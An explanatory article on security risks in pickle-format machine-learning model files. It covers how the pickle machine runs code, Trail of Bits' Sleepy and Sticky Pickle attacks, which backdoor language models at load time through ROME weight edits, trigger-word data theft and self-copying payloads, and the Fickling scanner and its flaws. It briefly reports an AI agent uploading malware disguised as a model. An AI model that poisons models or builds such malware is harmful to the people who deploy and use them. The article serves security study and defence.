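# Trail of Bits and Dan Guido on unsafe machine-learning model files

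## Why can loading a model file run an attacker's code?

Many machine-learning models circulate as files in pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a small program. Anyone who loads a downloaded model in this format runs that program on their own computer, with all the access their account has. If an attacker wrote part of the program, the attacker's code runs too. Python's developers were warning about this more than twenty years ago. Since 2021, the security firm Trail of Bits has worked on the implications for machine learning, where people routinely load strangers' files.

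Trail of Bits does research and consulting for clients in defence, technology, finance and blockchain. Dan Guido is its co-founder and chief executive, and has built it up since 2012 to more than 140 engineers, according to AI Council's short biography, *Dan Guido*. Members of his staff did the pickle research. Evan Sultanik, a principal security researcher at the firm, wrote the first piece, Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment*, in March 2021, and thanked seven colleagues for their help. Harmon, Sultanik and colleagues (2021) presented the research at a conference the same year, in *Exploiting Machine Learning Pickle Files*. One of the presenters, Suha Hussain, also contributed to the firm's later attack, Sleepy Pickle, which Boyan Milanov described in Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). Outside researchers Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*,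 credit Sultanik's team with first observing the risk that pickle's wide use creates in machine learning.

### Weights, files and model hubs

A trained model is mostly a very large collection of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. While a program is using the model, the weights are in memory inside Python objects. To save or share the model, the program has to turn those objects into a file, a process called serialization. Turning the file back into objects is called deserialization, or loading. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data-based formats, which store values in a fixed layout, from code-based formats such as pickle, which store instructions that the loading program carries out to rebuild the objects.

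Training a large model is expensive, so engineers often start from one that somebody else has trained, which they download from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. Applegate and Kellas report that the largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026. Attackers can use hubs for supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through a component the victim gets from someone else. An attacker can sometimes succeed just by uploading a tampered model under a name that looks like a popular one (typosquatting). *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which researchers found pickle models on Hugging Face that carried a payload, meaning hidden code that runs when the model is loaded. Some payloads stole login credentials, and others gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

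In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. People downloaded the repositories with pickle models more than 2.1 billion times a month, though most of those downloads went to repositories that also held a copy in a safer format. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes years of old models and is based only on file extensions. But they suggest that new models use pickle much less, while the old files stay online.

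### How the pickle machine rebuilds an object

The pickle machine is the interpreter inside Python that runs a pickle file's instructions to rebuild the stored object. According to comments in Python's source code, it has two data areas, a stack and a memo. Instructions add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from the top. The memo is a numbered store for objects that are needed more than once, such as an object that appears twice in a list. The machine executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The result is whatever is then on top of the stack.

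Sultanik traced this with the list [1, '2', {3: 4}], which holds the number 1, the text "2" and a dictionary (Python's lookup table) that maps 3 to 4.

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY_LIST | pushes an empty list | [ ] |
| MARK | pushes a marker | [ ], mark |
| BININT1 | pushes 1 | [ ], mark, 1 |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | pushes the text '2' | [ ], mark, 1, '2' |
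| EMPTY_DICT | pushes an empty dictionary | [ ], mark, 1, '2', { } |
| BININT1, twice | pushes 3, then 4 | [ ], mark, 1, '2', { }, 3, 4 |
| SETITEM | files 4 under 3 in the dictionary | [ ], mark, 1, '2', {3: 4} |
| APPENDS | moves everything above the mark into the list | [1, '2', {3: 4}] |
| STOP | returns the top object | (empty) |

The full trace also has five instructions that don't change the stack. Two open the trace and give the format's version and the size of the block that follows, and the other three each copy an object into the memo. A model file works the same way, with much bigger objects.

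The machine that runs pickle programs has no loops, conditionals or arithmetic, so a pickle program on its own cannot add two numbers. The machine also keeps the program separate from its data, so a program cannot rewrite itself as it runs. Sultanik grants that a reader might reasonably conclude that the machine is not Turing-complete, meaning it is less capable than a general programming language, and might wonder how such a format could do any harm.

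### GLOBAL and REDUCE

The danger comes from how pickle handles objects for which it has no dedicated instruction. It has instructions for numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, but not for an array type from a machine-learning library, so the file has to name the class or function that can rebuild the array. The instruction GLOBAL imports that class or function from a module, a unit of Python code, and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. Legitimate models depend on these instructions. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose array class has pickle record a function for reading weights from a file. When the file is loaded, the pickle machine calls that function to rebuild the array.

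By default, unpickling imports any class or function named in the data, according to the documentation for Python's *pickle* module. A file can therefore name functions that delete files, open network connections or pass commands to the operating system.

Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so an attacker cannot simply put a new function into the file. But as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, an attacker can store code as text and have the pickle machine pass it to a built-in Python function that runs text as code. The ordinary Python interpreter then runs it, with all the loops, conditionals and arithmetic that the pickle machine lacks. The comments in Python's source code also list function calls among the things the machine lacks, but this can only mean that a pickle program has no functions of its own, since it can call functions defined elsewhere.

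The victim may notice nothing, because the file still produces the expected object. REDUCE puts the function's result on the stack, and the machine moves on to the next instruction. Sultanik modified a pickled list to include a call that printed a greeting. On loading, Python printed the greeting and then returned the same list as before. In a second demonstration, based on the official tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, loading the altered model listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server. Sultanik said this could expose other people's work on cloud services that run customers' models, such as Microsoft's Azure ML. A payload can also alter the model's own weights as it loads, an idea Milanov later built into Sleepy Pickle.

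An attacker can sometimes run code with GLOBAL alone, without using REDUCE, because Python executes a module's statements the first time it imports the module. This danger is presumably narrower, since the module has to be somewhere Python can already find it.

Sultanik named GLOBAL and REDUCE as the two instructions that can execute arbitrary Python outside the machine, but Qin and colleagues list several others that import or call code. Among them are STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the name of the import from the stack, and BUILD, which can call the method an object uses to restore its state. They also include instructions that modify existing objects, because these can reach objects outside the model. Sultanik's explanation of the problem still holds, but anyone who checks a file only for GLOBAL and REDUCE will miss these other instructions.

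### Old warnings and a convenient format

Python programmers already knew about this risk. *3.14.6 Security*, a page of the Python 2.2 manual, warned that it is never a good idea to unpickle a string of dubious origin. As a partial safeguard, the loader in that version checked whether a programmer had marked certain functions as safe before calling them. In January 2003 Python's creator, van Rossum (2003), wrote in *Support for graceful ZODB Class renaming*, a message to a mailing list, "I don't think untrusted data should be unpickled, ever." He proposed removing the safety flag, and version 2.3 dropped the checks. The developers noted in the source code that nobody had done the security analysis needed to justify the checks, and that no use case warranted the work. Model hubs later created such a use case, but the format was already established. The current documentation advises readers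 to unpickle only data they trust, to consider signing data to detect tampering, and to consider safer formats such as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

Machine-learning developers nevertheless had good practical reasons to use pickle. It comes with Python, so they need no extra software. It lets them stop a training run, save its state and resume later, and it makes the finished model portable. Most importantly, it can save objects of classes they define themselves, while JSON by default handles only some of Python's built-in types. PyTorch adopted pickle as its default format for weights. The Register's 2021 story on the research, *Trail of Bits security peeps emit tool to weaponize Python's insecure pickle*, noted that NumPy and scikit-learn, two other common Python libraries, also support it.

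Sultanik adds a business reason. Companies regard their data and algorithms as the valuable part and the trained model as a free by-product, so they are relaxed about putting models online. Some libraries later added functions that automatically download models from the code-hosting site GitHub. A warning to load only trusted data works for programmers who reload their own files, but it is poorly suited to downloading other people's models. Sultanik also observes that many of the people loading models have no background in computer science, let alone security.

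### The report to PyTorch

On 25 January 2021, seven weeks before Sultanik's post appeared, Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and of PyTorch Hub, a site for sharing models, and recommended switching to a safer form of serialization. Sultanik's post sketches one way to do this. PyTorch already had functions that save a model's weights as a dictionary, which a program could easily write out as JSON. It lacked a comparable way to record the model's structure, such as the number and type of its layers. If PyTorch added one, the entire model could be saved in a JSON file. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, already worked without pickle.

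The maintainers replied two days later. According to Sultanik, they said they would consider adding more warnings. They also said that they vetted models on PyTorch Hub for quality and utility, but did not check publishers' backgrounds or carefully audit the code before adding a link. Users had to determine for themselves where a model came from and whether to trust it.

Trail of Bits did not think this was enough. Sultanik pointed to typosquatting, which was already spreading in public Python and JavaScript package repositories, and to a problem specific to model files. A cautious user who follows the maintainers' advice will read the source code that comes with a model, but that code still looks benign if an attacker has tampered only with the model file. To find the payload, the user would have to take apart the file itself with a tool such as Fickling, which the firm released with the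 post.

This second point seems to me-free readers of the exchange hard to answer.

*[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The point about tampered files is hard to answer."]*

Trusting a publisher does not help if someone else has replaced the publisher's file. Signatures would help, and Python's developers recommend them, but Sultanik knew of no machine-learning file format that included even a checksum, a short code for detecting changes. A signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe, as Hugging Face warns its users. The maintainers still had a point, because models often come with Python code that users must run anyway, so users must still decide whose code to run, whatever the file format.

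In February 2021, after the firm's private report but before its post, a developer known as KOLANICH opened a public discussion on PyTorch's GitHub page about pickle as a way to hide backdoors. According to The Register, other developers replied that there was already a warning.

PyTorch's maintainers have since added a restricted unpickler, a loader that refuses imports outside a permitted set. It arrived in version 1.13 and became the default in version 2.6. It is unclear whether the firm's report prompted these changes, since others were pressing for the same thing. PyTorch's *Security Policy* at version 2.6 says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The maintainers still do not count such risks as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Users can also switch the restriction off. The documentation recommends doing so for old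 files that contain a whole model object, but the security policy forbids it for any file the user does not trust.

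## What did the Sleepy Pickle attack show?

Before 2024, people who hid payloads in pickle files mostly targeted the computer that loaded the file. *Pickle Files* (2022), from the security company HiddenLayer, described three such files in public repositories. They installed Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic, ready-made tools for controlling other people's machines. The payload in Sleepy Pickle, which Milanov published in June 2024, instead changes the model itself in memory while the file is loading. The victim then deploys the altered model, which harms the people who use it, such as a company's customers.

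The attack starts like any other pickle attack. The attacker inserts a payload into a genuine model file and gets the file to the victim by intercepting a download, tampering with a supplier's files or tricking an employee.

According to Trail of Bits, the payload can alter both the model's weights and its code. Overwriting some of the weights changes the model's answers while leaving its code the same. The code can be changed because a model in memory is a Python object with functions attached, including the one that takes a user's input and returns the output, and Python lets a running program replace any of these functions. The attacker's function then receives every input and can change any output, while the weights stay the same. Comparing the weights in memory with the published ones would therefore reveal only the first kind of tampering.

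### Editing one fact in GPT-2-XL

The first of the firm's three demonstrations changed some of the 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model. A small patch made the model output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. The payload first checked the computer's time zone to decide whether to apply the patch, so an attacker could poison the model in one region and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

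Milanov made the patch with a modified form of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues devised ROME to study where language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They gave GPT-2-XL factual prompts and added noise to its internal representation of the subject, which made the model likely to answer incorrectly. Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the correct answer. Across 1,000 statements, they found an unexpected cluster of important states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

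Meng and colleagues treat one matrix of weights in such a layer, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a list of numbers that represents the subject (the key, k) gives a second list that carries what the model associates with that subject (the value). To plant a new fact, ROME computes the key, searches for a value v* that makes the model give the desired answer, and changes the matrix so that the key retrieves v*:

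W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C is a statistic of the keys the model computes on ordinary text, and including it keeps the edit's effect on other facts small. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk), which is v*, as intended. The added term is a single column multiplied by a single row (hence "rank one"), so it can be sent as two lists of numbers instead of a whole new matrix.

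ROME works well by its inventors' measures. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2-XL, the edited model gave the planted falsehood a higher probability than the truth almost every time, and did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On related subjects, which the edit was not supposed to affect, the model gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. But ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. If the same holds for the bleach claim, an edit attached to bleach might not surface when a sick person asks what cures the flu.

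These figures are not success rates for Sleepy Pickle, because Milanov modified the method and used a different kind of claim. The Trail of Bits posts describe demonstrations but give no success rates. They don't report how often the model repeated the bleach claim or how many phrasings triggered it, and they give no measurements to support the statement that the rest of its knowledge stayed intact.

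Using ROME to plant a falsehood also had a precedent. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used it to make another open model, GPT-J-6B, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a misspelling of the original developer's name. On one benchmark, ToxiGen, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which they took as a sign that evaluation would hardly detect the edit. But ToxiGen concerns toxic language, so it was unlikely to catch a false claim about the moon. The more important difference from Sleepy Pickle is that Huynh and Hardouin's file contained the altered weights, so anyone with the original could have compared the two, while Milanov's file contained the original weights plus instructions for altering them later.

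Those instructions add less than 0.1% to the file's size, according to Trail of Bits, and nobody would notice so small an increase. The pickle-based copy of the model on Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl / pytorch_model.bin* page is 6.43 GB, and 0.1% of that is 6.43 MB. At roughly four bytes per weight, that is room for about 1.6 million replacement numbers, far more than a rank-one edit needs.

### Stealing data and adding links

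The other two demonstrations replaced the function that produces the model's output and left the weights unchanged. Neither needed ROME or any knowledge of how the model works internally.

One attack targeted applications that summarize a company's documents and meetings. The replacement function recorded the private data that users submitted and checked for a secret trigger word. When a document containing the word arrived, the model returned all the stored data in its answer. An attacker would wait for data to build up, then submit such a document through the application's public interface. Trail of Bits says that firewalls and data-loss-prevention tools, which scan for confidential material leaving a network, cannot prevent this because the data leaves as ordinary output. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a company could also inspect the output. The attacker must also reach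 the same running copy of the model as the victims, which would be difficult if the service keeps its customers separate.

The last demonstration used a model that summarizes web pages. The replacement function added malicious links to the summaries. Readers might click these links because they trusted the application. The firm suggests that a more careful attacker could tailor each link to the page, or insert scripts if the application's output can contain them.

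### Why comparing files misses the change

Sleepy Pickle tampers with the model only in memory, so an administrator who extracts the weights stored in the file will find that they match the published ones. Comparing the file before and after loading it also shows no change.

The first post goes further and says that the exploit leaves no trace on the disk. This can't be quite right, since the payload is in the pickle file. The second post, Trail of Bits' follow-up on a variant called Sticky Pickle, makes an exception for the infected file. Anyone with a trustworthy checksum for the clean file can use it to detect the infected one. Hugging Face's page for GPT-2-XL displays such a checksum. The checksum doesn't help if the attacker tampered with the file before the publisher computed it, or if the victim never checks.

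Milanov points out that an attacker can put the payload in a pickle file that isn't a model and corrupt any model loaded with it. This works because the payload runs in the same Python process as everything else the program has loaded and can reach other objects there. A team that downloads its model from a careful publisher can still have it corrupted by, say, a small file of preprocessing settings. Presumably this applies even if the model itself is in a safer format.

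A laboratory test from October 2026 confirms that a model's weights can change at runtime without any change on disk. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) served a small language model from a file and asked it the same question with and without a ROME edit. The file was identical both times, but the answers had fundamentally different meanings. The edit changed the weights directly in the graphics processor's memory, where security tools that monitor files, processes and network traffic had nothing unusual to observe. The model knew only a handful of questions and answers, and Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a product for detecting such edits. They delivered the edit through a malicious Python library instead of a pickle file, which suggests that pickle is only one of several ways to carry out this kind of attack.

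### Sticky Pickle

People who download a model often train it further on their own data and save the result as a new file. Trail of Bits expected that saving this file, which the attacker doesn't control, would usually disable Sleepy Pickle. This is clearest for replaced functions, since pickle doesn't store their code. Altered weights would presumably be saved in the new file with all the others, where a comparison could find them.

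Sticky Pickle gets around this by copying itself. While the model is loading, the payload stores a copy of itself with the model and changes Python's function for saving pickle files, so that saving the model also saves the payload. The payload then attacks anyone who loads the new file, as well as later users who build on that version. The variant also disguises its payload to make it harder for scanners and human analysts to recognize.

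### How new was it?

Sleepy Pickle's central idea was already in Sultanik's 2021 post for Trail of Bits, although Milanov called the technique novel. Sultanik also suggested that the changes could be as subtle as a single flipped bit and could depend on the time of day, time zone, host name, language or network address. The time-zone check in the bleach demonstration closely follows that last suggestion.

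Researchers outside the firm had already patched running models in memory, leaving no permanent change to the system. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes patches that made a model misbehave only on inputs with a chosen trigger. The researchers tested them on four models, including an image classifier and one that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car. Two of them, Norwitz and Kim, had presented the approach earlier in conference slides titled *StuxNNet*. Costales and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already run code on the victim's machine, with administrator's rights if necessary, and then had to search its memory for the weights. With Sleepy Pickle, loading the file lets the attacker run code and gives them direct access to the model.

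Trail of Bits added a practical way to deliver a known kind of tampering, and working examples on language models. The firm made a narrower claim for Sticky Pickle, saying that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet demonstrated persistence and evasion in pickle attacks.

An attacker who can run code on a computer can steal passwords, install malware or delete everything. According to Trail of Bits, the attacker might still choose to corrupt a model, for example by changing what a chatbot says about bleach, because they don't know where the payload will run. A well-defended company loads models in a sandbox (an isolated environment), gives them few privileges and blocks most outgoing traffic, so an ordinary payload may achieve little there. A corrupted model can still do harm, because it only needs to read users' input and send them answers, which the company has to allow for the model to be useful.

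This is a good answer for a locked-down commercial service. It is much weaker for a researcher's laptop, where passwords are easy to reach and stealing them benefits the attacker sooner. An attacker who tampered with a popular model could also reach the users of many services at once. The most popular pickle-based model that Qin and colleagues found among recent Hugging Face repositories had 7.2 million downloads a month.

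The attack can also survive a standard defense, converting the model to a safer format. In Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*, David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC Group suggested that companies that must use a pickle model could load it in a sandbox and convert it to safetensors there. That would contain ordinary malware and discard any replaced functions. But if the payload edits the weights during loading, the conversion would save the edited weights into the new file. Brauchler called conversion a "Band-Aid" because users would still have to trust whoever made the model. He preferred to design applications so that a misbehaving model cannot hurt anyone.

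### What real attackers have done

The known incidents involving pickle files fit the sceptic's view much better. In 2024 JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counted about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. The one it examined most closely, from a user called baller423, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker run commands on the victim's machine. JFrog extracted the payload with Fickling. The connection led to an address on a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher. JFrog then let a decoy computer full of fake secrets connect to an attacker's server, but no commands arrived before the connection ended a day later.

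JFrog's count is hard to interpret. It is supposed to include only real, harmful payloads, yet the same article says that most "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face come from researchers and bug hunters trying to show that code runs, for example by opening the calculator. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, reports that about 20% of the counted models opened reverse shells and about half could hijack "objects" on users' devices. Hijacking "objects" could include interfering with a model, but JFrog describes no case of this.

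A larger survey, *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern. It checked 705,991 Hugging Face models and identified 91 as malicious, or about one in 7,800. Of those 91, 76 used pickle or a closely related format. The main behaviours were remote control, theft of sensitive information and harmless proofs of concept. The survey may have undercounted tampering, because its detector looked for behaviour typical of ordinary malware, such as collecting system information and sending it over the network. It might have missed code that quietly edited a few weights.

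In January 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two more models to Hugging Face, which removed them within 24 hours. Both carried a typical reverse shell, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a method. The pickle data in both files broke off shortly after the payload, so loading them could not have produced a working model to tamper with.

Security practitioners now count tampering among the dangers. In *ModelScan*, McRee (2025) lists stolen credentials, theft of the data sent to a model, and altered results among the uses of malicious model files. Yet McRee's own demonstration read a file of cloud credentials and did not change the model's prediction. More recent attackers have also favored stealing credentials over tampering. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 JFrog found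 an AI agent uploading a fake Llama model whose files held a credential stealer instead of weights. JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that even the intruders in a breach Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 took credentials, and that the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models.

No pickle file in these cases changed how a model behaved towards its users. The closest real example used another format, GGUF. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that altered the template wrapped around each prompt so that the model would print a command for unpacking malware hidden in its own file.

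## Can a scanner make pickle files safe to load?

Fickling, the tool JFrog used to extract baller423's payload, lets an analyst examine a pickle file without loading it. Its page on PyPI, Python's public package index, describes it as a decompiler, analyzer and rewriter for pickle files. Trail of Bits released Fickling in 2021 and has since changed how the tool evaluates files and its own view of how far users can rely on the results.

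### Reading a file without running it

Fickling has its own version of the pickle machine, which works through the instructions symbolically, recording each import or function call instead of performing it. It produces a short Python program that would build the same object as the pickle file. An analyst can read this program, and Fickling checks it for suspicious signs.

A pickled list of four numbers decompiles to a single statement that assigns [1, 2, 3, 4] to a variable called "result", with no imports or function calls. Sultanik's "Hello World" file from 2021, the altered list that printed a greeting, must also contain a function call, and the finished list doesn't use what that call returns. In an example on PyPI, Fickling rates a similar file "overtly malicious" because the file calls Python's built-in function for running text as code and stores the result in a variable that it never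 uses. The unused variable is much weaker evidence than an unsafe import, according to Trail of Bits' March 2024 post *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems*.

The best verdict Fickling can give a file is "likely safe". It looks for known signs of an attack, so it can miss a call to a harmful function it doesn't recognize. The decompiled program gives only the function's name, so an analyst can't tell from that alone what an unfamiliar function would do.

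Fickling can also insert code into a pickle file, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Trail of Bits says it wants the tool to be usable for both offensive and defensive security. Defenders need malicious samples to test their scanners, and the firm later made its own by injecting payloads into clean files.

The March 2024 post announced three additions to Fickling. The tool could now give its results in a structured form that other programs could act on, with a severity rating, an explanation and the names of the checks that flagged the file. It could also decompile, check and alter PyTorch files, which usually wrap pickle data in a ZIP archive. Finally, it could identify which of eight PyTorch formats a file uses, and whether the file is a polyglot, meaning it is valid in two of them. PyTorch's ordinary loading function accepts four of the eight, so a scanner that expects only the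 most common one could look in the wrong place. Qin and colleagues found that existing scanners can miss dangerous behaviour both when locating the pickle data in a file and when interpreting what it will do.

### From blocklist to allowlist

In September 2025, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* announced a different approach. The firm said that existing scanners all relied on blocklists of known dangerous imports. (Qin and colleagues classify one of them, PickleScan, as a hybrid that also uses an allowlist.) A fully effective blocklist would have to cover the dangerous imports in virtually every Python library, which the firm considers impossible. To demonstrate the problem, it uploaded a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not flag it. The file used an undisclosed import that lets an attacker replace the model with another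 from the internet.

Fickling's new scanner uses an allowlist instead. After studying published attacks and drawing on its own experience, Trail of Bits concluded that a pickle file cannot carry an exploit if everything it imports meets four conditions:

- It cannot execute code or lead to code execution, whatever form the code takes.
- It cannot read or set an object's attributes or items.
- It cannot import other Python objects or get hold of ones already in memory.
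- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

The first condition excludes the obvious payloads, and the others exclude indirect attacks. For example, a function that reads attributes might let an attacker start from a harmless object and reach a dangerous function attached to it.

An allowlist is practical only if legitimate models need few imports. Trail of Bits found that most popular models on Hugging Face use the same few. It inspected the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the top repositories and put the innocuous ones on the list. A programmer can turn on the protection with one call at the start of a program. Fickling then acts as a restricted unpickler, checking every import while Python loads a file and stopping with an error if the import isn't on the list. Users can add imports that their own models need, but they have to make sure these are safe, or ask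 the firm to review them.

### What the 2025 test measured

Trail of Bits tested Fickling on clean pickle files from public Hugging Face repositories and on malicious files made by injecting payloads into the clean ones. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. At that rate, 10,000 clean files would produce about 100 false alarms. If malicious models are as rare as in Zhao and colleagues' survey, about one in 7,800, a collection of that size would contain only one or two. Almost every alarm would be false, and a user who gets used to adding refused imports to the list of allowed ones might add a dangerous one.

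The 99% figure could also be too favourable. The post doesn't give the size of either set or specify whether the clean test files were separate from the 3,000 that the firm used to build the list. If they overlapped, the test is weak evidence of how Fickling handles unfamiliar models.

The 100% figure is limited evidence of safety because the testers wrote the attacks themselves. An ordinary payload needs at least one import that isn't on the list, and Fickling refuses all such imports, so its design almost guarantees a perfect score. A harder test would challenge attackers who know the list to do damage using only the permitted imports. The firm relies on its manual review of the list to protect against such attackers.

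Accuracy figures also leave out files that a scanner cannot process. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of model scanners, therefore measures how often scanners complete a scan as well as how often they are right. When Kellas and colleagues used Fickling to trace the imports in 1,500 repositories, models from 74 of them failed to download or could not be traced.

### The firm's earlier objection

In its March 2024 post, Trail of Bits wrote that restricted unpicklers "are not a foolproof solution". In June, when it published Sleepy Pickle, it called scanning and restricted unpicklers ineffective against dedicated attackers. Fifteen months later, it offered a restricted unpickler with "strong security guarantees" in a post that did not discuss the earlier judgement.

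The allowlist addresses much of the objection. A dedicated attacker can search Python's many libraries for a dangerous function that is missing from a blocklist, but an allowlist blocks every function that isn't on it. The loader should also stop Sleepy Pickle, whose payload has to import something that can run code. Sticky Pickle's disguises would presumably not help, since the loader checks each import when the file requests it.

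An attacker could still try to combine permitted functions in unintended ways. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an intruder who cannot bring in new code combines code already on the machine. They cite 2022 work by Huang's team, which devised ways around restricted unpicklers outside machine learning. For well-built unpicklers, which forbid looking up attributes and items, the team's method was essentially to search the list of permitted functions by hand for something useful. Fickling's second condition forbids the same look-ups. Kellas and colleagues knew of no successful attack of this kind on a model, but considered the question open.

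The guarantee therefore depends on how well the firm reviewed each import, and it covers only code. If an attacker edits the weights before saving the file, as Huynh and Hardouin did with PoisonGPT, the file needs no forbidden import and will load normally. Trail of Bits ends the 2025 post by saying that the best protection is to avoid pickle entirely.

### Flaws in Fickling

Since December 2025, researchers have reported many ways to get a malicious file past Fickling. By November 2026, vuln.today's *Fickling* page listed 11 flaws in the tool with numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. All 11 concern Fickling's static checker, which examines the decompiled program to assess whether the file is safe before it is loaded. None of the descriptions mentions the load-time protection from September 2025.

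The first flaw, CVE-2025-67747, was a gap in the blocklist. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67747* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the list lacked two modules that an attacker could use to run code. Trail of Bits added them in version 0.1.6. In six of the other flaws, the checker similarly missed a dangerous module or rated its risk too low. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) describes several high-risk modules that the checker failed to flag.

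Other flaws were in the analysis itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22612* (2026) explains that Fickling dropped some imports while translating a file into Python, so it never checked them. Another advisory in GitLab's database, from February 2026, reports that an attacker could suppress every warning about certain dangerous calls by adding one trivial instruction.

The maintainers often responded by making the blocklist longer. CIRCL's *GHSA-R48F-3986-4F9C* (2026) records that they added several more modules in March 2026 after another report, even though the firm had called blocklists inherently limited six months earlier. They also said they don't regard ways around the unused-variable check as security issues, which is reasonable because the check provides such weak evidence.

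One flaw did affect the allowlist. The static checker had its own allowlist check, meant to catch imports that the blocklist missed. NVD's *CVE-2026-14535 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains why it never caught any. Each check worked properly on its own, but the checks shared a record of imports already reported, to avoid duplicate warnings. An earlier check added every import to this record, including those it had not flagged, so the allowlist check skipped them all.

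OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every version before 0.1.12 as affected. The 2025 post doesn't specify whether its test used the static checker or the load-time protection. If it used the static checker's default settings, the allowlist may have contributed nothing to the 100% result. The patch, quoted in *CVE-2026-14535* by the security company SentinelOne, removes the allowlist from the default checks, so the static checker apparently depends on its blocklist and other warning signs again. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14535* (2026), a threat-tracking page, had no evidence as of 15 November 2026 that anyone had exploited the flaw.

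Two more flaws, both affecting versions up to 0.1.12, became public on 30 October 2026. In one, the checker classed some functions as safe only because they came from Python's standard library. In the other, it treated a way of reaching a method that runs code as an ordinary import. Trail of Bits released version 0.1.13 on 3 November, but it is unclear whether that version fixes either flaw.

The load-time allowlist has a better record so far than the static checker, though researchers may simply have examined the static checker more closely. Users could easily miss the difference. Trail of Bits' product page, *Fickling*, describes the tool as best for "scanning untrusted model files before you load them", which is the use these flaws undermine.

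### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted unpickler also uses an allowlist, which by default covers a small set of PyTorch's own functions and classes. For two years users had to switch the unpickler on. In November 2024, *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice on PyTorch's developer forum, announced that it would become the default. To illustrate the danger of ordinary loading, the notice cited an attack by a ByteDance intern on large computing clusters. The change reached most users with version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) released on 29 January 2025.

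Eleven weeks later, a flaw in the earlier versions became public. According to *CVE-2025-32434*, by the blogger metriclogic26, the security researcher Ji'an Zhou had shown that a malicious file could run code in version 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restriction on. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6 had already fixed it, but programs that depended on older versions were exposed, including vLLM, which runs language models on servers. vLLM's developers had turned on restricted loading to fix an earlier vulnerability, but Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* reports that this did not solve the problem, because vLLM's standard installation came with PyTorch 2.5.1.

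A later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted unpickler. Before version 2.10.0, a malicious file could corrupt memory while loading and potentially run code that way. Even a carefully chosen allowlist doesn't protect against a bug like this in the program that enforces it.

The more common complaint is that the loader rejects harmless models. Of 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader rejected under its default rules. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times a month. Some libraries respond by turning the protection off. For example, the loading function in flair, a text-analysis library, disables it because flair's models need imports that PyTorch does not permit.

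### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to load more pickle models while keeping the security of an allowlist. Many users have no safer copy to use instead. In the team's March 2025 survey of popular repositories, people downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only in pickle.

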